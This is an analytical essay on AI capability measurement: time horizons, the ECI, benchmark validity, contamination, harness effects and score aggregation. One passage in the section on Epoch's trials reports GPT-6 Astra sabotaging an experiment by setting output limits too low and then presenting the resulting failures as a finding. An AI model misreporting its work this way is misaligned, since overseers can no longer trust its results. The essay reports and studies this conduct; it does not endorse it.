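Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The formula predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. In this example it is about 71 minutes.

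METR's formula is almost the same as the ECI's, but the way it measures difficulty is an important improvement. METR measures difficulty separately from AI performance, by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. Time also has a true zero, and a ratio of two times is the same in minutes as in hours, but that doesn't by itself make the horizon a ratio scale of capability.

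### Minutes or doublings

Lewis tests this reading on two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, this gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress in AI, including the invention of language models, the first reasoning models and Opus 4.5 itself.

The gain looks ordinary when measured in doublings. Going from 293 to 719 minutes takes about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8.2 to go from one minute to 293. The large gain in minutes is not specific to Opus 4.6, because each time a quantity doubles, it adds as much as all its earlier growth combined. On the 80% horizon, the gain between these two models is smaller, at about 40% of all the earlier growth.

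Lewis suggests that time horizons in minutes grow so quickly because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets steadily harder. A mathematics student might recall 7 × 8 in a second, solve an equation in a minute and spend weeks on a proof. Studies of test questions fit this idea, as people's answer times roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Lewis is right, a steady rise in an AI model's ability would appear as an exponential rise in its time horizon.

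Measuring gains in doublings also makes the choice of who times the tasks matter less. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks from METR's own code. If people that fast had timed every task, every horizon would be about a tenth as long, but the number of doublings between two models would be the same.

Some evidence suggests that doublings of the time horizon form an interval scale for METR's tasks. When METR compared different curves, using the same slope, β, for all AI models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than using a separate β for each model. With a shared β, the formula is a Rasch model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, about 1.5 if β is 0.6. A person could still reasonably deny that going from one minute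 to two is as big a gain in capability as going from ten hours to twenty.

The same progress therefore looks steady on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in their data was roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in their original units. At their estimated pace of 0.55 units a year, C rises in a straight line while the horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year. Changing the vertical axis from linear to logarithmic makes the horizon's growth a straight line too.

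### The latest horizons and METR's cautions

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

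METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a contractor would be, while an employee already knows the code and their colleagues. Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear success criteria. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

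The longest horizons were the least certain. METR called figures above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its earlier tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Confidence intervals often ranged from half the estimate to twice the estimate, mainly because the estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, apparently because the model was unusually good at a few of them.

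Using other reasonable curve shapes also changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When a model does fail some, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

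The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same number.

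ErnestScribbler could not test whether the times for the hardest tasks came from the best professionals. If they did, those tasks would appear too short compared with the easy ones, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than if the same people had done every task.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Both measures seem to show AI progress accelerating in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models began improving roughly twice as fast in April, and time horizons also began to grow faster. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes the change to reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released that September.

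Lewis suggests that the tests may have changed instead. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The ECI's formula should correct for this, but only correctly if every benchmark's curve has the assumed shape. Many of the new benchmarks also test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best, so adding them may have given those skills more weight in the index.

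The time horizon may have a similar fault. METR joined a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and progress appears to accelerate just as the leading models finish the first set and move on to the second. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they have more steps. Suppose an improved model gets each step right 99.5% of the time instead of 99%. Its success rate rises by half a percentage point on a one-step task, but from 37% to 61% on a task with 100 steps that must all go right. A curve with a single slope cannot fit both kinds of task, which might also be why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when its results on short tasks improved.

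WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, shows no acceleration in 2024, which supports this explanation. But it is only one benchmark, and Lewis concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive. New benchmarks could be sharper, and the formula could still correct for them properly. Most of the scores also come from recent models, so very easy and very hard benchmarks may look less sharp simply because most models score near the top or bottom of them.

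The evidence for the other explanation has a weakness too. Since September 2024, the highest ECI value has risen more than twice as fast among reasoning models as among other models. If steeper benchmarks had stretched the scale for all models, progress among the other models should have sped up as well. But a scale that gives extra weight to reasoning would favour reasoning models, so this comparison can't rule out the second part of Lewis's explanation.

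Comparing companies gives a further check. If sharper benchmarks stretched the scale above a certain level, every company's progress should appear to speed up as its models pass that level. Ho and colleagues published capability estimates for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, which give these rates:

| Company and models | Period | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
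| OpenAI: GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic: Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | July 2023 to October 2024 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) to Claude Opus 4 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's progress sped up sharply and Anthropic's hardly at all, although the two companies' models passed through much of the same range. This counts against the explanation that the scale simply exaggerates gains in part of that range. It also complicates the explanation that reasoning models caused the speedup, since Claude Opus 4 also reasons at length. The comparison uses very few models, and choosing other models or dates would give different rates. For example, OpenAI's early progress looks slow partly because GPT-4 was already strong in 2023.

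### A policy that depends on the answer

Anthropic's safety policy now depends on this kind of comparison. One of its thresholds is crossed when capabilities advance twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

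Part of this evidence is Anthropic's faster progress on the ECI. If each point gained since October 2025 were worth half as much capability as an earlier point, gaining twice as many points a year would not mean that capability was growing faster. METR also had other evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

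### The case for Epoch's linear scale

Epoch AI claims that its scale is linear, but people's reactions to new models don't always match the differences in score. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people found GPT-5's improvement less impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable.

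A better defence is that the scale makes several relationships simple. Ho and colleagues' method used no information about release dates or human task times, yet the leading models' capability rose roughly linearly over time and was also roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon. A scale that badly stretched some regions and squeezed others would be unlikely to produce both results. Physicists have a similar reason to prefer a temperature scale on which the gas laws are simple.

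This is a good reason to use the ECI instead of an arbitrary rescaling of it, such as its square, but it is weaker evidence that the steps are equal. The ECI and the time horizon both rely on logistic curves, and people design new benchmarks to be slightly too hard for the best current models. That habit could make progress look steady even when it isn't.

### What would settle the matter

Evaluators could start by repeating each analysis with several link functions. Scores of 5%, 15% and 30% lead to three different conclusions about the pace of progress, depending on the scale, but scores of 20%, 30% and 60% show progress speeding up on all three scales. The gains are 10 and 30 points in raw accuracy, 0.54 and 1.25 with the logistic link, and 0.29 and 0.86 with the log-log link. Someone could still construct a link function that reverses this result, but they would have to justify using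 it.

Evaluators could test Lewis's explanation of the 2024 acceleration by running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty and has about the same slope throughout. If the acceleration didn't appear on these tasks, changes in the benchmarks probably caused it. Refitting the ECI with only the older benchmarks would be easier but less convincing. The data are already sparse, so dropping the newer ones might hide the acceleration just by making the results noisier.

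It would help more to connect points on the scale to something outside it that people already value, such as revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But a total can grow at an increasing rate even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another has revenue of 1 and multiplies it by ten. The total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so it grows 3.6 times, then 4.8, then 6.7. Something like this seems to have happened, because Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and making up more of the total, while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold.

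Success on real work is closer to what people mean by capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI values with figures for AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, the number of doublings would be the same, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. If that continues, a doubling on METR's tasks will correspond to less than a doubling in OpenAI's own work.

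## Whether scores hold beyond the test

Most people who use a benchmark score care about tasks that weren't in the benchmark. Suppose models A, B and C score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test, then take a second test that should require the same ability.

If they now score 89%, 81% and 70%, the scores hold. This supports claims about amounts, such as "A gets about nine in ten questions of this kind right". If they score 60%, 45% and 30%, only the ranking holds. We can still say that A is better than B, but A's 90% was a poor predictor of how often it would succeed elsewhere. If they score 35%, 50% and 40%, neither the scores nor the ranking holds, and the first result supports only claims about the first test.

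### Reworded questions and new versions

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper for ICML 2026, Paul argues that people who report "95% on Benchmark X" often make two claims at once. They claim that a method beats its rivals, which requires only a reliable test, and that a model has some capability, which requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Paul derives the testable prediction that rewording questions without changing their structure should leave the ranking of models intact, while changing the structure should make scores collapse.

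To test the first half, Paul compared how models from the same cohort ranked before and after rewording, using 264,761 paraphrased questions. The rank correlation, τ, was above 0.9. τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Ten models form 45 pairs, so at most two pairs could swap with τ above 0.9, though one of those pairs could be the top two models.

This is good evidence against one kind of contamination, in which some models have memorised the exact wording of the questions and others haven't. It doesn't rule out contamination that raises every model's score equally. Rankings can also miss differences that matter to users. Paul found two models that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in sensitivity to paraphrase.

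Paul also compared benchmarks with their successors. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. They also fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, though the ranking there stayed the same. This evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from paraphrases, which change only the wording, because a successor usually changes several things, including the difficulty.

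### A harder test or an invalid one

Scores could be lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified because Pro is harder, not because Verified is flawed. A student can likewise get 94% in one mathematics exam and 78% in a harder one without the first exam being at fault.

One check is whether every model's score falls on a harder benchmark by the amount that the extra difficulty predicts. The leading model fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. If both benchmarks have logistic curves with the same slope, a model that scores 80% on Verified should score about 48% on Pro. If it scored 20% instead, part of its Verified score probably came from something that didn't carry over, such as having seen the solutions. An unchanged ranking is a weaker check, because models can keep their order while some fall much further than others.

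Another check is to give both tests to people. If people find them equally easy but models do far worse on the second, general difficulty can't explain the gap. The ARC-AGI series suits this check because its designers look for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, 2026) reports that people stay close to perfect accuracy on all three versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the first and 68.8% on the second. *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* (Particle.news) reports that the same model scored 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, and attributes the 0.37% in Paul's comparison to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

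These results may not mean that the earlier scores were poor evidence of an ability to handle unfamiliar problems, because ARC-AGI-3 differs from its predecessors in more than novelty. The first two versions consist of static puzzles, and the third consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, lists exploration, planning and memory among the new capabilities the games require. A model can fail at these and still be good at static puzzles.

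The scoring changed too, so the 84.6% and the 0.37% are percentages of different things. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so wasted moves lower the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, even though people can solve every game.

The third difference is the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

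OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the benchmark's organisers later saw the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's memory features. On the second harness, at the highest reasoning setting, the model took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's models the same simple interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through such an interface.

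The harness doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is a large improvement under similar conditions. The earlier models also made mistakes that don't look like simple forgetting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes replays in which models noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule, or mistook the game for a different one.

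So the collapse in Paul's comparison was real for those models under those conditions, but it is weak evidence that ARC-AGI-2 scores were invalid. The scores were a poor guide to how a model would play interactive games, though they may have predicted well how it would do on other static puzzles. ARC Prize is similarly careful about the new scores, saying that GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't prove general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

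Scores on SWE-bench Pro have also risen. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, above the 77.8% in Paul's comparison.

### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of whether benchmark designers look for such problems before they publish. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

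The reviewers answered the same questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers. On average, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

Designers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of construct validity was included in 53.4% of the papers, and 31.2% included a comparison of the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

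Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If one model gets 83% on 200 questions and another gets 80% on a different sample of 200, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so the 3-point lead may well be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues also explain how a sound exam can become a misleading benchmark. Students sit the American mathematics competition AIME without calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers, which are difficult for language models. This limitation doesn't matter in a student competition, but it would matter to an engineering firm.

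The review covers published papers up to 2024, so it can't show how good the newest benchmarks are. A missing definition or significance test gives users less evidence for deciding whether to trust a benchmark, but it doesn't make the benchmark invalid.

### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination, training towards the test and lenient marking can all raise a score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

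SWE-bench has had problems with leaked solutions and weak tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes a 2024 study in which Aleithan and colleagues corrected for both problems and one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. In 2025, Yu and colleagues added stronger automatic tests, which changed leaderboard rankings in roughly 25% to 41% of cases. Rankings that stay the same when questions are paraphrased can therefore still depend on how strictly answers are marked.

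In 2026, Epoch tested directly for the effect of prior knowledge by having models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The original is nearly a decade old, so models' training data includes a lot about it, while the sequel came out that year. Mantell and Stewart report that, at the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the model's higher win rate there doesn't mean prior knowledge was useless. We can adjust for the difficulty using human results. Top players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. If GPT-6 Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its runs in the sequel. It won 35%, so knowledge of the old game may have helped a little but can't account for most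 of the model's success. The human figures are estimates, and the whole gap between 41% and 35% could be noise.

Training towards a test is harder to detect, because the training material can closely resemble the test without containing any of its questions. Vahdati notes that the winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. After that much practice, the score shows how well a system has learned one type of puzzle. It would be much better evidence of general reasoning if the model had never seen such a puzzle.

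In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon concludes that researchers should validate a benchmark separately for each system. Two models may reach the same score in different ways, and the score then supports different conclusions about them. Such validation is difficult because developers rarely publish everything they trained on, but users can approximate it by testing each new model on a few fresh tasks.

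### From scores to real work

Even without leaks or special training, a test can be much easier than real work. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems for businesses, includes tasks that require reasoning about documents. The leading systems scored above 90% on these tasks but far worse on another benchmark that used real document collections. *IBIB* accepts that the two tests can't be measuring the same construct and that the one with the higher scores has to explain the difference. Its likely explanation is that its documents were artificial, ran to thirty pages instead of tens of thousands, and always contained the evidence needed for the answer.

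*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks for office work still follow the methods of older language-processing tests, so a higher score doesn't reliably mean better work. Epoch's trials on its own tasks are a good way to test this, because we can compare the results with Epoch's index.

In the October round, each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier grading criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented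 these failures as a key finding about the models.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on those that required judgement. Benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks because those are easiest to mark, so they probably overrepresent the part of the job that models do well. The newer models in the November round also fell short of the employee standard.

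The rough order of the models did carry over. The two leaders in the October trial were also near the top of Epoch's index, and open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. Six models and eleven tasks provide only modest evidence, but the result fits the second outcome, in which models keep their ranking but not their scores.

Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole projects that clients would pay for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose quickly, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5's score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro therefore did not indicate how often it would succeed on freelance projects in general.

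In early 2025, METR ran a field experiment that measured productivity instead of success. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had reported that 3.7 Sonnet scored about 62% on SWE-bench Verified. These models are now old, so the trial doesn't show how much Fable 5.2 would speed up the same people. But it shows that a model can solve most of the problems in a software benchmark without saving experts any time, since they still have to write instructions, wait, and check the results.

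### Weak validity or slow adoption

Benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's measured effect on the economy. This could be because the benchmarks have weak validity, and models that score well still can't do real work when employers give it to them. It could also be because adoption is slow, and few employers have given models the work they can already do.

Epoch's trials and the Remote Labor Index largely rule out slow adoption as an explanation for their results, because the testers gave the work directly to the models and nobody had to change a company's procedures, buy a licence or overcome a manager's doubts. METR's experiment removed only some of the obstacles to adoption, since programmers with more practice might have used the same tools better.

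Epoch also adopted AI quickly for one task, making simple charts. It dropped the task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates the task in its daily work. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact lags because work that meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the faults. If they are right, a model's scores can improve for a long time with little economic effect, until its work is good enough to use and employers quickly hand over the task.

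This may be true of Epoch but not of most employers. An organisation that studies AI will notice a useful model sooner than a hospital will, and has fewer rules about who may sign off the work. Dropping tasks that models can do also makes the trial harder over time, so models could improve substantially while the average in later rounds stays the same.

Other employers could separate the two explanations with a blind test. They could mix finished work by a model and by employees, then ask managers which pieces they would accept. If managers accepted both equally often and the firm still didn't use the model, slow adoption would be the problem. If they rejected most of the model's work, its benchmark scores would have been a poor basis for thinking it was ready.

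### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that benchmarks only have to support comparisons. A researcher comparing two training methods wants to know which is better, and it doesn't matter whether the winner would score 90% or 60% on some other test. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* argues that comparing methods under controlled conditions depends on relative rankings, which don't change when a distortion affects all the models alike. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, for example, every good model loses about the same number of points.

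The evidence for this reply is fairly strong. Paul found that rankings stayed stable after paraphrasing and on SWE-bench Pro. Even a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses can carry over to new tests. Lee had found GPT-6 Astra ahead on Epoch's general index but behind on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 new tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. The newer model came first overall but was again weak at software engineering.

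But many distortions affect some models more than others. Suppose model A can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and model B can solve 65%, but half of the questions leaked into A's training data. A will get all of those right and 60% of the others, for a score of 80%, and will appear well ahead of B. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* uses synthetic experiments to show that such effects can reverse rankings. Leaks are less of a problem for a researcher who trains both models on the same data than for a customer who compares products from two companies.

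Saturation also makes rankings unreliable, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that many widely used benchmarks quickly became saturated. For example, GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 at six reasoning settings. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the highest setting came first. The highest setting came second on the other harness, but scores there ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and these differences are too small for the order to mean much.

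Models also need to be tested under the same conditions for their scores to be comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The reports were right that Astra was ahead, but they greatly exaggerated its lead.

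Even a reliable ranking doesn't show an employer whether the best model is good enough for a job. It also doesn't show a regulator which models are dangerous, because the second-best model may be able to do the same harm as the best.

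## How benchmark scores are combined and what justifies it

Claude Fable 5 did far better on SWE-bench Pro than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Summing up the model in one number requires a rule for combining results like these, and two reasonable rules can rank different models first.

### The choices behind one number

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category has 25% of the weight. Coding's 25% is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%).

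Before averaging, Artificial Analysis must put all scores on one scale. Terminal-Bench produces a percentage, but AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo rating. The firm subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to this component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. A model would have to raise its Terminal-Bench score by 7.5 percentage points to gain as much. The formula determines how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on the other, and no observation shows that this ratio is right.

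Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes a different adjustment, for the company's Open LLM Leaderboard. It subtracts the score expected from random guessing and rescales the remainder to run from 0 to 100. On questions with two options, guessing scores 50% on average, so one model's 90% becomes 80 and another's 70% becomes 40. The gap between the two models doubles, which doubles the benchmark's influence on a plain average.

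Evaluators must also decide how to handle missing scores. Suppose one model scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and another model's developer publishes only an 85 on the first. If we average the available scores, the second model wins by 85 to 60 because its score on the hard test is missing. Gaps can also be related to a model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* gives the example of LiveCodeBench, whose table of 72 models and 1,055 programming problems is 88.8% full. Older models took the 713 or 880 problems that existed at the time, and they also tend to be weaker. An evaluator can run the missing tests, leave out incomplete models, estimate the missing scores from similar models, or fit a statistical model, as Epoch does for the ECI.

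### Estimated and defined indices

An index can estimate a trait that supposedly exists already, as the ECI does, or it can be defined by its ingredients, as a consumer price index is defined by a basket of goods. The arithmetic may look much the same, but Hardy and colleagues point out that the two differ in the direction of causation. The trait produces the scores in the first case, whereas the scores produce the index in the second.

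Anyone who defends an estimated index has to show that the trait exists and that the scores depend on it. If they do, the benchmarks should correlate, and replacing some of them with equally good ones should hardly change the estimates. The weights are then an empirical question, because they depend on how closely each benchmark tracks the trait.

A price index doesn't need evidence that its components move together. It includes both rent and bread because households pay for both, even if their prices move in opposite directions. Similarly, the publisher of a defined index of AI capability has to say who will use it, for what decision, and why its tests cover what matters to those users. Weak correlation with other benchmarks is a reason to drop a benchmark from an estimate of general capability, but dropping it from a defined index might remove something that users need and that no other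 benchmark covers.

The Intelligence Index is a defined index, meaning that its benchmarks and weights determine what it measures. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of professional work. Version 5.0.1 leaves that benchmark out, so it is a different index, just as a price index would be different without rent. If the index estimated a real trait, it could still estimate the same trait after such a change. When statisticians change what a price index includes, they usually calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while so that people can link the two series.

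The ECI has features of both kinds. Epoch AI fits the weights statistically, but it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A benchmark's economic value is a good reason to put it in a basket, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark tracks an underlying trait.

### Two averages with different winners

Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 70 and 48. A ranks first by the arithmetic mean, 60 to 59. B ranks first by the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of a model's two scores, by about 58 to 52.

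A has the higher arithmetic mean because its 20-point lead on the first benchmark is larger than B's 18-point lead on the second. B has the higher geometric mean, which depends on ratios, because its score is 1.6 times A's on the second benchmark, while A's is 1.29 times B's on the first.

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the arithmetic mean lets great strengths make up for severe weaknesses. In Fourati's view, general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability. Fourati uses GPT-5's published scores on ten abilities, including a zero for storing long-term memories. The scores' arithmetic mean is 58%, their geometric mean is 16%, and their harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 0%.

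GPT-5's score of 16% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with one hundredth would give about 40%. Epoch's treatment of perfect scores raises a similar problem.

Fourati also lists published results for four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of them and has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean, 42.3 to 39.7. The reversal is due to ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can understand a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2 on it and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, by about 46 to 43. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on both averages, because it has the best score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks.

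Which average is better depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the intended use. An agent that operates a computer will fail if it can't read the screen, however good it is at mathematics. That weakness matters little if the user can give the screen work to another model. Letting a good score offset a bad one is even harder to justify for hazards.

### Which comparisons survive rescaling

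Suppose the testers remove a sixth of the second benchmark's tasks because no model can solve them. Every score on that benchmark is multiplied by 1.2, so A now has 36 and B has 57.6. The arithmetic means become 63.0 and 63.8, so B overtakes A even though the deleted tasks gave no information about which model was better.

The geometric means become about 57 and 63. Both grow by the same factor, so B still leads. But the geometric mean requires a ratio scale, and it isn't obvious where a benchmark's zero should be. If the first benchmark has two-option questions and we correct for guessing, A's 90 becomes 80 and B's 70 becomes 40. With the original scores on the second benchmark, the geometric means are then 49 for A and 44 for B, so A leads.

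| Rule | Changes that never affect the order |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Adding a constant to any benchmark, or multiplying all benchmarks by the same positive factor |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying each benchmark by its own positive factor |
| Rules that use only each benchmark's ranking | Any increasing function, chosen separately for each benchmark |

If one model beats another on every benchmark, its lead survives all these changes under any of the rules.

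### Majorities that go in a circle

Using only rankings avoids arguments about units and zeros, but majority comparison can then fail to identify a best model. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on the first and third benchmarks, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. Each model therefore loses to another by two benchmarks to one.

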